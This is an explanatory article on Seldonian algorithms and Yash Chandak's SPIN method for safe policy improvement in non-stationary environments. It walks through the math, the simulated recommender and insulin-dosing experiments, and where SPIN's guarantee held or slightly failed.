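# Yash Chandak's place in Philip Thomas's Seldonian algorithms program

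## What a Seldonian algorithm guarantees, and where it assumes a fixed environment

Yash Chandak is a computer scientist who extended Seldonian algorithms to environments that change over time. A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user define undesirable behavior and keeps the probability of producing it below a level the user chooses. Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed the idea with colleagues, and Chandak completed his doctorate under Thomas in May 2022. His main contribution is SPIN, a 2020 algorithm for safely improving a decision rule as the environment drifts. According to his website, he later did a postdoc at Stanford University with Emma Brunskill, one of Thomas's coauthors, and has been a member of the technical staff at Cohere, which builds language models, since 2024. *Command A* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues,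 2025), Cohere's report on one of those models, lists him as an author.

Chandak is not an author of either founding paper. Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Andrew Barto and Brunskill first set out the framework in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun joined them for the version people usually cite, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. On the project's website, Thomas names these six and lists Chandak separately as a student working on guarantees that still hold under "nonstationarity", meaning changes in the environment.

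### The constraint and its three requirements

Machine learning usually starts from a set Θ of possible solutions and an objective function f. A solution θ might be a line through some data, a classifier or a rule for treating patients, and the algorithm looks for the θ with the highest f(θ). A user who wants to rule out some behavior can either remove the bad solutions from Θ or add a penalty to f. Thomas and colleagues criticize both approaches. Removing bad solutions requires knowing which ones they are, and nobody can tell by inspection which settings of a large neural network will make a robot hurt someone. A penalty needs a weight, and the right weight depends on data that the user has not analyzed. In the preprint's toy problem of predicting job applicants' aptitude, a weight off by a factor of two either allowed too much discrimination or reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

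The Seldonian framework shifts this work to the person who designs the algorithm. An algorithm a takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D). The designer looks for the a that maximizes f(a), where f now scores whole algorithms, subject to

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − αᵢ for every constraint i = 1, …, n.

Here g measures undesirable behavior, and a solution is acceptable when g is zero or less. The failure probability α (δ in Thomas and colleagues' notation) is the highest allowed chance of returning an unacceptable solution. Finding the best algorithm a is generally intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the constraints but only has to attempt to optimize f. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

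The probability in this formula comes only from the randomness of the data; a particular solution is either acceptable or not. With α = 0.05, if someone drew many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most 5 percent of the runs would return an unacceptable solution. The formula does not limit how bad those solutions are.

In UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, written for a general audience, Thomas explains that the framework requires the designer to supply an interface that lets the user define g without knowing its value for any solution. The classifier in the *Science* paper accepts typed expressions. For example, a user might enter |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to keep the difference between men's and women's false negative rates to at most 0.1. For a medical problem, a doctor may only need to mark the days on which something went wrong. The algorithm must give its high-probability guarantee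 for whatever g the user picks, even though the designer cannot know g when writing the algorithm.

A Seldonian algorithm must also be able to return "No Solution Found". A user may ask for two kinds of fairness that no solution can satisfy together, or demand near-certainty from a few records, and an algorithm that had to return a solution anyway would break its guarantee. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian, so the objective f has to score that output low. Users also need an existing rule to fall back on when no solution is found. A clinic can keep its current prescription, for example, but the framework may not fit where a new decision has to be made regardless.

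### Splitting the data, searching and testing

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. The preprint's regression algorithms put 20 percent in the first part and 80 percent in the second. The algorithm uses the first part to search for a candidate, the solution with the best predicted f among those predicted to pass a safety test. It uses the second part to run that test, which computes an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − α. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

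The algorithm uses separate data for the search and the test because a search through thousands of solutions tends to turn up one that looks safe by luck, and that solution would look safe again if tested on the same data. So a user who gets "No Solution Found" cannot simply run the algorithm again with the old test data. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from Thomas's project, lists how to reuse that data intelligently as an open problem. It also describes a "hack" in the search step, where the algorithm doubles the predicted width of the test's margin to avoid proposing candidates that would narrowly fail.

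How far one can trust the guarantee depends on the bound. Suppose the test has m independent measurements of g for the candidate, with average ḡ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

ḡ + b √(ln(1/α) / 2m),

where b is the range within which every measurement must fall. This is valid for any sample size and any distribution within that range. Student's t-test gives

ḡ + (s/√m) · t,

where s is the standard deviation in the sample and t is a constant from a statistical table, about 1.65 for large samples at α = 0.05. That bound is exact only if the average follows a normal distribution, which for large samples is often roughly true. The gain is considerable. Take 1,000 measurements with a possible range of 1 and an actual standard deviation of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.039 to the average and Student's t about 0.005.

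Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on an approximation of this kind. On the job applicant problem, across 2,000 trials, their Hoeffding version needed around 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. The Student's t version needed about 1,500 and still kept its failure rate under 5 percent. They conclude that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, so most of the program's algorithms for practical use are quasi-Seldonian. These include algorithms that depend on bootstrap methods, such as SPIN, which estimate uncertainty by resampling.

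### Predicting grades

In a test on records from 43,303 Brazilian students, the group used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's grade point average, on a four-point scale, over the first three semesters at university. They defined undesirable behavior as a difference of more than 0.05 points between the average prediction errors for men and for women, and set α = 0.05. Ordinary linear regression predicted too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.28 points. A neural network and a random forest did much the same, with gaps of 0.27. The basic quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, but its overall error was slightly larger.

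This is good evidence that ordinary methods discriminate on such data and that the constraint removes the discrimination, but weaker evidence for the 95 percent guarantee. In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues trained on all the students but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every student. Any two of those training sets differ only by swapping one student for another, so the 43,303 runs are nearly the same run repeated.

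The classification experiment in the later paper is a better check on the failure rate. Thomas and colleagues predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, applying five definitions of fairness in turn and using 250 trials with varying amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two leading fairness methods, each violated at least one.

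### Learning to dose insulin

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions, and it needs a few more terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of interaction, such as a day of insulin treatment. At each step the policy earns a numerical reward, and its performance is the expected discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

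J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where π is the policy and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A safety test is harder here than in regression. One can run a new regression line over old records and see how large its errors would have been, but a patient who had received different doses would have produced different records. Estimating how one policy would perform from data collected with another goes by the name of off-policy evaluation, and UMass Amherst puts versions of it with confidence bounds at the core of Seldonian reinforcement learning. The standard tool is importance sampling. If β is the old policy and π the new one, each past episode gets the weight

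[π(a₁|o₁) / β(a₁|o₁)] × [π(a₂|o₂) / β(a₂|o₂)] × …,

with one factor for each action a taken on an observation o. An episode that the new policy would have been twice as likely to produce counts double. The average of the weighted outcomes is then an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would have done, provided the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. The estimate can be very noisy, because a long product of ratios can become enormous for a few episodes and almost nothing for the rest.

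The group applied this to type 1 diabetes. Each policy was a bolus calculator, the formula that sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal. A detailed simulator of human metabolism stood in for the patient, and each episode was one day. Undesirable behavior meant an increase in low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma and death. Instead of splitting the data as usual, the algorithm tested a short list of given candidates on all of it. Thomas and colleagues explain in the preprint that this is legitimate because each of the l candidates has to pass at the stricter level α/l, which keeps the total chance of a mistake within α.

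For comparison, Thomas and colleagues ran a similar algorithm without the constraint, which picked the policy that scored highest under importance sampling. It often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its rewards already included a penalty for low blood sugar. They report in *Science* that the Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials and that it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 200 would put the true failure rate for that simulator below about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Stanford News noted at the time that the group was not ready to try the algorithm on real people.

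### Where the fixed environment comes in

The constraint in the insulin study has the form

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ].

H is the history of one episode, θ₀ is the initial policy, θ is the proposed one, and the user chooses r′ so that −r′(H) measures how undesirable the history was. When g is zero or less, the new policy does at least as well as the old one on average, though individual bad days can still happen. Neither expectation has a time index, so each policy has a single expected score, which is the same in the month that supplied the data as in the month when the patient starts using the new policy.

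This is the assumption of stationarity, that the environment's dynamics and rewards are the same in every episode. It allows a hundred past days to count as a hundred draws from one distribution, which the bounds above require, and it makes a bound on the past also a bound on the future. The regression algorithms rely on a similar assumption, since the preprint treats each student's record as an independent draw from one fixed population.

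A made-up example shows the harm that can result if the assumption fails. Suppose a new policy would have beaten the old one by 1.9 points in the first week of data, and that this advantage falls by 0.1 points every week. The average advantage over 30 weeks is 0.45 points, so with enough data the policy passes the safety test. When it goes into use in week 31, it is 1.1 points worse than the policy it replaced. Collecting more episodes in each of the 30 weeks would only tighten the estimate around 0.45.

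In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (2022), Chandak argues that real applications break the assumption of stationarity. He starts with medicine and cites the *Science* paper's safety guarantees as an example of results that need stationarity. A single patient's physiology and behavior would have to stay the same from day to day, but the patient ages and is never the same age again. For a whole population, hospitals and public health would have to stay the same, but both keep changing, partly because of the treatments that earlier policies recommended. He also gives examples outside medicine. Students change as they learn, a robot's motors and joints wear out, and drivers respond differently to a warning system depending on how often it has been wrong.

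Some of this change has only outside causes, and Chandak calls it passive non-stationarity. The drivers are an example of active non-stationarity, where the change depends on the system's earlier actions.

The *Science* paper treats each day of insulin treatment as a separate episode, and Chandak objects to this too. Blood sugar in the morning depends on the insulin injected the day before, so the days are not independent even if the patient's body never changes. Forecasting the trend caused by ageing would not by itself fix this problem.

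His examples show that the assumption is false, but not how much that matters in a given case, which must depend on how fast the environment changes. A patient's metabolism may drift very little over the one to five months of data that the insulin algorithm needed, in which case the old guarantee would be nearly right. The safety test can't be used to check this, because it averages over the whole period and ignores the order of the days.

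## How SPIN makes a safe update when the environment changes

SPIN keeps the episodes in order and judges a new policy by a forecast of its performance rather than by its average past performance. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues introduced it as an extension of Seldonian algorithms in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). They represent a changing environment as a sequence of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning, with one MDP per episode. The dynamics and rewards can differ between episodes, but the possible situations and actions and the discount factor γ stay the same.

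### The guarantee

Let J(π, i) be the performance of policy π in episode i, and suppose that k episodes are over. The user supplies a safe policy, such as a doctor's first prescription, and a failure probability α. SPIN aims to choose a policy that satisfies

Pr(J(π_new, k + h) ≥ J(π_safe, k + h)) ≥ 1 − α,

where h is the number of episodes ahead. (Chandak and colleagues write δ for h, which has nothing to do with the δ in the *Science* paper.) With α = 0.05, there should be at most a 5 percent chance that the chosen policy does worse than the safe one h episodes from now.

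Both sides of the inequality refer to the same future episode, so "safe" is relative. If a patient's body changes so much that the old prescription becomes dangerous, an equally dangerous new one still satisfies the inequality.

Nobody has data from episode k + h. If the environment can change in any way, the first k episodes provide no information about that episode, and the only way to meet the guarantee is to keep the safe policy forever. To do better, an algorithm must assume something about how the environment changes.

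### Why slow change in the environment is not enough

Earlier work usually limited how much the dynamics and rewards can change between consecutive episodes, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Suppose that, for every situation and action, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most εP in total and the expected reward by at most εR. Chandak and colleagues prove that any policy's performance then changes by at most

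L = γ·Rmax·εP / (1 − γ)² + εR / (1 − γ)

per episode, where Rmax is the largest possible size of a reward. The trouble is the (1 − γ)², which is tiny when γ is close to 1. Take γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1, εP = 0.001 and εR = 0, so that the rewards stay fixed and the dynamics barely move. L is then 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 per episode. Discounted returns can only lie between −100 and 100, so 21 episodes ahead the bound rules out nothing.

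Chandak and colleagues give an example where the bound is exact, but they set γ = 0, which removes the first term. A small calculation suggests that this term isn't too pessimistic for the worst case. In the calculation, a policy gets a reward of 1 at every step of a very long episode, for a discounted return of 100. The environment then changes so that each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a state where the reward is −1 from then on. This changes the probabilities by 0.001 in total and lowers the return to about 90.6. The loss of 9.4 is close to the 9.9 that the bound allows.

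Slow change in the environment can still cause fast change in performance. Chandak calls this a "negative result" in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*.

### Assuming a smooth trend in performance

Chandak and colleagues therefore make their assumption about performance directly. For every policy there must be a set of weights w such that its performance in episode i is

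φ(i)·w + ξᵢ,

where φ(i) is a short list of functions of the episode number and ξᵢ is random noise. With φ(i) = [i, 1] the trend is a straight line. With φ(i) = [1] it is a horizontal line, which is the stationarity assumption again, so the older methods are a special case. SPIN normally uses a Fourier basis, a set of waves of different frequencies plus a constant, which can follow many kinds of smooth curve.

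The noise has to average zero and be independent from one episode to the next, but its size and distribution can vary, and nobody needs to know them. Each policy can have its own w, but a single φ, chosen in advance, has to fit every policy the algorithm might consider, which is a demanding requirement.

The assumption of smooth performance is plausible for a treatment whose effect fades gradually or a robot whose battery wears out, but it is harder to connect to what an expert knows. A doctor may have a good idea of how fast insulin sensitivity changes, but Chandak lists the meaning of smooth performance in terms of dynamics and rewards as an open question.

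### Estimating the past and forecasting the future

SPIN starts by asking how a policy π would have done in each past episode. It answers with a form of importance sampling that weights each reward separately:

Ĵ(π, i) = Σₜ [π(a₀|o₀) / βᵢ(a₀|o₀)] × … × [π(aₜ|oₜ) / βᵢ(aₜ|oₜ)] × γᵗRₜ.

Here βᵢ is the policy used in episode i. The weight on the reward at step t includes only the actions up to step t, since later actions cannot have affected that reward. The estimate is unbiased as long as every βᵢ gave every action at least some minimum probability. The algorithm must store the probabilities of the actions taken, but not the old policies.

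This step also requires the non-stationarity to be passive, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect how the environment changes between episodes. The formula estimates how π would have performed in the environment as it was in episode i. If earlier actions had shaped that environment, using π from the start would have led to a different one.

The forecasting method comes from a paper published earlier the same year. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, fit a curve through the k estimates by least squares and extend it to the episode they want to predict:

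Ĵ(π, k + h) = φ(k + h)(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY.

Y is the column of past estimates, and row i of the matrix Φ is φ(i). The method has to predict only one number per episode, however complicated the environment is. A user with a simulator of human metabolism would not have to model how the metabolism changes.

In a noise-free example, a candidate policy's performance falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.4 over ten episodes, while the safe policy's stays at 0.6. The candidate's average is 0.7, so a test that compares averages favors it. But its performance drops by about 0.067 per episode, so a straight-line forecast for episode 11 gives 0.33, below the safe policy's 0.6.

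The formula is really a weighted sum of the past estimates. For a straight line through ten episodes, the weights on episodes 1 to 10 when forecasting episode 11 are

−0.20, −0.13, −0.07, 0, 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40.

A good result in episode 1 lowers the forecast, because it makes the later results look more like a decline. Chandak and colleagues point out that methods with only positive weights cannot do this. An average weights every episode equally, and methods that favor recent data give old episodes smaller weights but never negative ones. Neither can predict that a policy with a worse but improving record will overtake one with a better record.

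The weights add up to 1, so the forecast is still unbiased if the environment is stationary. But if all ten estimates are equally noisy and independent, the weights above give a forecast with about 4.7 times the variance of the plain average. Someone who uses SPIN in a stationary environment will therefore need more data to approve the same improvement.

A straight line is often too rigid. In a simulated recommender system where a user's interests rose and fell, Chandak and colleagues got poor results with straight lines but good results with Fourier and polynomial curves. They also tried a weighted version of the regression, which reduces the noise from importance sampling but introduces bias. SPIN uses the unweighted version, and its proof relies on the estimates being unbiased.

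The 2020 forecasting paper also includes Prognosticator, an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest forecast but has no safety test. In the SPIN paper, Chandak and colleagues write that it would be "irresponsible" to use their earlier method where safety is critical.

### Measuring the uncertainty with a wild bootstrap

A forecast needs a margin of error, and a user has only one history to calculate it from. The patient goes through each day once, and nobody can rerun the same month to see how much the forecast would have varied. SPIN creates alternative histories with a method called the wild bootstrap:

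1. Fit the trend to the k estimates and record the error in each episode, meaning the gap between the estimate and the curve.
2. Toss a fair coin for each episode and reverse the sign of its error if the coin comes up tails.
3. Add the resulting errors to the fitted curve to get an alternative history, fit a new trend to it and make a new forecast.
4. Subtract the original forecast from the new one and divide by a standard error calculated from the alternative history. Call the result t*.

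There are 2ᵏ ways to assign the signs, so even ten episodes allow 1,024 alternative histories. Chandak and colleagues used 500 for each safety test in their experiments. Sorting the values of t* shows how far a forecast tends to miss, in units of its standard error. If ŝ is the standard error of the original forecast, then

lower bound = Ĵ − ŝ × (a high percentile of t*),

upper bound = Ĵ − ŝ × (a low percentile of t*).

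The low percentile is normally negative, so subtracting it gives an upper bound. In the example without noise, all the errors are zero, so changing their signs has no effect and the forecast has no margin.

Chandak and colleagues reject the ordinary t-test, though it would be simpler, because it assumes normally distributed errors of equal spread. Importance sampling errors are neither normal nor equally spread, because a few episodes can have very large weights and the spread depends on the policy in use, which may change between episodes. With n episodes, the error in the t-test's stated confidence shrinks like 1/√n, while bootstrap methods can reach a rate of 1/n^1.5.

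Other kinds of bootstrap fail for different reasons:

- The pairs bootstrap draws episodes at random, together with their estimates. That suits survey respondents, but the episode numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are a fixed sequence and not a random sample.
- The residual bootstrap moves errors from one episode to another, which makes sense only if they all have the same spread.
- The block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive episodes. It can handle errors that are related over time, but it assumes the process is stationary.

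The wild bootstrap keeps every error in its own episode, so a noisy episode stays noisy in each alternative history and the order of episodes never changes. But it sets each error's sign by a coin toss, which removes the skew that importance sampling tends to produce, where many errors are small and a few are huge. This is a weakness because skew was part of the case against the t-test.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true future performance with a probability that approaches 1 − α as the number of episodes grows without limit. The proof requires the trend assumption with a Fourier basis, independent episodes and the minimum probability for every action. SPIN counts as quasi-Seldonian because the proof does not guarantee this probability for any particular finite number of episodes.

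### Finding a candidate and testing it

In each cycle, SPIN runs the current policy for h episodes, splits the new data between a search set and a test set, uses the search set to look for a candidate policy, and tests that candidate on the test set.

The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest lower bound. Searching for the highest forecast instead could favor policies whose forecasts are high but very uncertain, and these would tend to fail the test. The algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps, following the derivative of the lower bound, which it computes through the whole bootstrap. The bootstrap includes a sorting step, but a tiny change in the policy doesn't change the order of the sorted values, so the algorithm can treat that order as fixed when it takes the derivative.

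SPIN does two things only during the search. It reads the bounds directly from the sorted forecasts without calculating a standard error for each, which is faster but less accurate. It also adds a bonus for policies that keep some randomness in their actions, because the chosen policy will supply the data for the next round, and importance sampling works badly on data from a policy that nearly always does the same thing.

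In the safety test, SPIN calculates a lower bound on the candidate's future performance and an upper bound on the safe policy's. It forecasts the safe policy's performance too because a prescription that worked last month may work less well next month. Each bound may fail with probability α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α. SPIN adopts the candidate only if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

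The table adds made-up margins of error to the earlier example. The safe policy has a forecast of 0.60 and an upper bound of 0.68.

| Candidate's record over ten episodes | Average | Forecast for episode 11 | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1.0 to 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Keep the safe policy |
| Rises from 0.4 to 1.0, little noise | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.90 | Adopt the candidate |
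| Rises from 0.4 to 1.0, much noise | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.60 | Keep the safe policy |

The candidate in the last row is probably better than the safe policy, but the data do not show it with enough confidence. The test is also cautious because it compares two separate bounds. Forecasting the difference between the two policies and calculating a single bound on that would cancel any noise they share.

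Some details of the published algorithm differ from the simple description:

- **The period.** When h is more than 1, SPIN tests the average performance over the next h episodes. A policy can pass and still be worse in the last of them.
- **The margin.** The pseudocode passes α/2 to a routine that halves it again. Read literally, each bound has a failure probability of α/4, which makes the test stricter than it has to be.
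- **The fallback.** Chandak and colleagues describe an approved candidate as replacing the safe policy. In the complete pseudocode in his thesis, Chandak never changes the safe policy, so a failed test brings back the doctor's first prescription and not the most recent approved update.
- **The test data.** SPIN adds new episodes to the old test set and uses all of them again in the next round, although each test should strictly have fresh data. Chandak and colleagues accept this error in exchange for narrower margins.

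### What the user can and cannot specify

In the notation of the Seldonian framework, SPIN has one behavioral constraint:

g(π) = J(π_safe, k + h) − J(π, k + h).

SPIN's constraint looks much like the one in the insulin study, but it adds a time index and doesn't let the user choose r′, the measure of what counts as undesirable. The user sets α and supplies a safe policy, and undesirable behavior always means earning less reward than that policy.

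SPIN relaxes the assumption of stationarity, but its interface gives the user much less control than the original framework's does. In the original framework's job applicant problem, Thomas and colleagues even let the user decide how much worse a large prediction error is than a small one, or an overestimate than an underestimate.

In the diabetes case, the reward covers the risks of both high and low blood sugar, so a new policy could cause more low blood sugar, make up for it with less high blood sugar, and still pass the test. The user could penalize low blood sugar more heavily in the reward, but would then have to choose a weight, which the Seldonian framework was meant to make unnecessary.

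It seems possible to give the choice of r′ back to the user. Nothing in the wild bootstrap depends on the forecast quantity being a reward, so SPIN could estimate r′ for each past episode, forecast it and test the new policy against the safe one on that basis. Several things would have to change or hold:

- The trend assumption would have to be true of r′ for every policy. Smooth total reward does not imply this, since a steady total can hide a sudden rise in low blood sugar and an equally sudden fall in high blood sugar.
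- r′ would have to stay within fixed limits, because the proof needs bounded noise.
- If r′ depends on the episode as a whole, such as whether blood sugar ever fell below some level, SPIN could not weight each step separately. It would need the full product of ratios for the episode, which is noisier.
- The search would have to forecast two quantities, the reward it wants to increase and the r′ that the candidate must pass on. With several constraints, it would also have to divide α among them.

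Rare harms would probably be the hardest case. If severe low blood sugar happens on one day in a hundred, a few months of data contain only one or two episodes, which is very little to estimate a trend from.

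## How well SPIN's guarantee holds, and when it fails

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations with the failure probability limited to 5 percent. They give exact figures for only one. In that simulation, SPIN stayed under the limit when the environment was fixed or changed slowly, and slightly exceeded it when the environment changed faster. A Seldonian algorithm that assumes a fixed environment exceeded it by much more.

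### The two simulations

In the first simulation, an online recommender chooses products for one user, and the reward for recommending each product rises and falls seasonally. The safe policy recommends each product with a probability proportional to its reward in the first episode, as an expert might have set it.

The second uses an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. As in the earlier insulin study, each episode is a day and the policy is a bolus calculator:

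insulin = (current blood sugar − target blood sugar) / CF + meal size / CR.

CF and CR are numbers that a doctor tunes to the patient, and the safe policy uses values that are close to the best ones for the first day. After that, the virtual patient's insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other traits move back and forth between two settings.

Chandak and colleagues ran both simulations at four speeds of change, where speed 0 means no change. They compared SPIN with an algorithm from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a 2015 paper by Thomas and two coauthors. Like SPIN, that algorithm has a safety test, but its test compares the policies' average performance over past episodes.

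Both algorithms have settings that a user must choose, such as the number of episodes between updates. Chandak and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm at each speed in each simulation. They averaged over all of them, rather than reporting the best result as researchers often do, because the best result shows only what an algorithm can achieve and not what it is likely to achieve. Averaging suits a claim about safety, since a user could not test a thousand settings on a patient to find the best one. The averages include runs in which SPIN had too few waves to fit the trend exactly. But some settings may have failed much more often than the average.

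### Results for the recommender

The first three rows show how often each algorithm used a policy worse than the safe one. The last three show the average improvement over the safe policy, on a normalized scale.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than safe policy: SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Worse than safe policy: stationary test | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
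| Worse than safe policy: forecast, no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement: SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement: stationary test | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement: forecast, no safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

SPIN's failure rate exceeded its 5 percent limit at speeds 2 and 3. In their blog post, Chandak and colleagues accurately describe the rate as "near" the limit, but the guarantee requires it to be at or below the limit. They ran each of the 1,000 settings ten times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for an excess of about 1.5 percentage points. If the experiments followed the published pseudocode literally, which halves α twice, the intended limit was 2.5 percent and the excess is larger.

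These percentages count every decision to keep the safe policy as a success, as the Seldonian guarantee does. But a patient who has just received a new policy would want to know how often new policies are worse than the safe one. If, hypothetically, SPIN had adopted a candidate half the time, an overall failure rate of 6.6 percent would mean that about 13 percent of the adopted candidates were worse.

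When the environment did not change (speed 0), SPIN improved on the safe policy by 27 percent less than the stationary test did, because it allowed for a trend that did not exist. In the changing environments, SPIN gained two to three times as much as the stationary test.

The safety test does more than the forecast to keep the failure rate down. Without the test, the forecasting algorithm used worse policies nearly 40 percent of the time in changing environments. Its average improvement was lower than SPIN's at speeds 1 and 2 and almost the same at speed 3.

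The original submission did not compare SPIN with variations such as the forecasting algorithm without a test. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, complained that this made it hard to tell which parts of SPIN mattered. The published paper adds such comparisons, including one with a version that searches for the policy with the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound. That version's failure rates were within half a percentage point of SPIN's at every speed, and it gained slightly more at three of the four speeds. So the cautious search, which Chandak and colleagues chose for safety, seems to add little once the safety test is in place.

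They also varied the share of data used for the test. With 25 percent instead of 50, the failure rate in changing environments fell to between 3.6 and 5.4 percent, but SPIN gained less because fewer candidates could pass. Every version's failure rate exceeded 5 percent at the two higher speeds.

Chandak and colleagues report that SPIN and the stationary test achieved similar improvements in the diabetes simulation, but only SPIN did so safely. The stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but lost that benefit by adopting others that were worse than the doctor's.

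This evidence is coarser, with one run per setting instead of ten. It also relies on an indirect measure, because nobody can calculate a policy's exact performance in this simulator. For each episode, Chandak and colleagues compared the average result of the runs that had moved away from the safe policy with that of the safe policy. Averaging lets a very good policy in one run offset a bad one in another.

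### Why slow change was the most dangerous

The stationary test's failure rate was highest at speed 1, the slowest change in the experiment, where it was almost 20 percent, four times the limit. The rate fell as the environment changed faster.

Chandak and colleagues attribute this to how often the test approves a new policy. Faster change makes rewards fluctuate more, so the estimates of past performance vary more and the test's margin of error grows. Few candidates can then pass, and the algorithm falls back on the safe policy. When change is slow, the margin stays narrow, and the test approves policies whose advantage has already begun to disappear.

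As a simplified example, suppose a candidate looks 0.45 points better than the safe policy on average over 100 past episodes, but the environment has changed and the candidate is now worse. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the margin from Student's t is about 0.33 and the candidate passes. If faster change raises the standard deviation to 5, the margin is about 0.83 and the candidate fails. The assumption of a fixed environment is false in both cases, but it lets the worse policy pass only in the first.

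The improvements in the table fit this explanation, since the stationary test gained less at speeds 2 and 3 than at speed 1. Chandak and colleagues call it a "popular misconception" that assuming stationarity does little harm when change is slow.

The stationary test never failed at speed 0, however, so its failure rate must fall again as change becomes slow enough. The experiment included no speeds between 0 and 1, and its speeds are simulation settings that do not correspond to any measured rate of change in patients. A clinic therefore cannot use these results to work out whether its own patients change at a dangerous speed. The results do show that slow change is not by itself a reason to trust the stationary test.

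### How much data, and how many updates

A reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper asked how much data SPIN needs before a user can rely on it. The published paper gives no figure, and its proof does not cover any finite number of episodes. The paper's example run for the recommender lasts 2,000 episodes, which would take about five and a half years for a patient with one episode a day.

Later methods give guarantees for limited data, but they again assume a fixed environment. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and an improved but untested one, and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. With a limit of 3, an action that the safe policy takes 10 percent of the time could rise to about 30 percent. The method uses data from the safe policy to set this limit so that the expected harm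 stays below a level the user chooses. The guarantee holds for a finite sample, but a footnote limits it to stationary environments. It also controls average harm, whereas SPIN tries to control the chance of adopting a worse policy.

Recent work on language models makes the same assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on people's preferences and then applies a Seldonian safety test. The guarantee holds only if users' prompts follow the same distribution after release as in training, and the paper leaves changes in that distribution to future work.

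Replacing SPIN's two separate bounds with one may be an easier way to make its test less cautious. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents a method that computes a single lower bound on the difference between the two policies. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method wrongly approved a policy at most 5 percent of the time. Those experiments varied the gap between the existing policy and the best one but not the speed of change, so they do not show that the method would work on forecasts.

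Reusing the test data is another possible source of error. Chandak and colleagues argue that this error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming stationarity, and SPIN's much lower failure rates support this. But they did not test a version of SPIN that uses fresh data every time, so it is unknown how much of the excess at speeds 2 and 3 comes from reuse.

SPIN's guarantee also covers only one update at a time. If each update had an independent 5 percent chance of being worse than the safe policy, the chance of at least one bad update would be 40 percent after ten and 64 percent after twenty. With an update every eight episodes, a user would expect about 12 bad updates over 2,000 episodes. Each does limited damage because SPIN runs a new test in the next cycle and returns to the safe policy if no candidate passes. A user who wants 95 percent confidence over ten updates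 could set α to 0.005 for each, but this would widen the margins and lead to fewer improvements.

### When the trend assumption is wrong

The reviewers disagreed about how much SPIN's assumption of a smooth trend matters. The most favorable reviewer listed no weaknesses, while another wrote that it was unclear how many real problems have such a trend. The paper's scores were 9, 7, 6 and 6.

The same reviewer asked whether adding information to the description of the situation could account for the change. This might work if the cause is measurable. For example, if a clinic could measure insulin sensitivity every day, the policy could use it directly. Adding only the date would not help, because the clinic would still have no data from future dates.

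Chandak and colleagues recommend a goodness-of-fit test before using SPIN, to check how well a curve describes the past data. They also state that SPIN may not be safe when there are jumps. The test cannot rule out a sudden change after the data end, such as damage to a robot or a patient starting a new drug.

Sudden changes are also hard for other methods. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that, for example, lose a leg and later get it back. Existing methods generally could not both obey the safety limits and remember how to act in earlier conditions, even though the researchers made the problem easier by telling the algorithms when each change happened.

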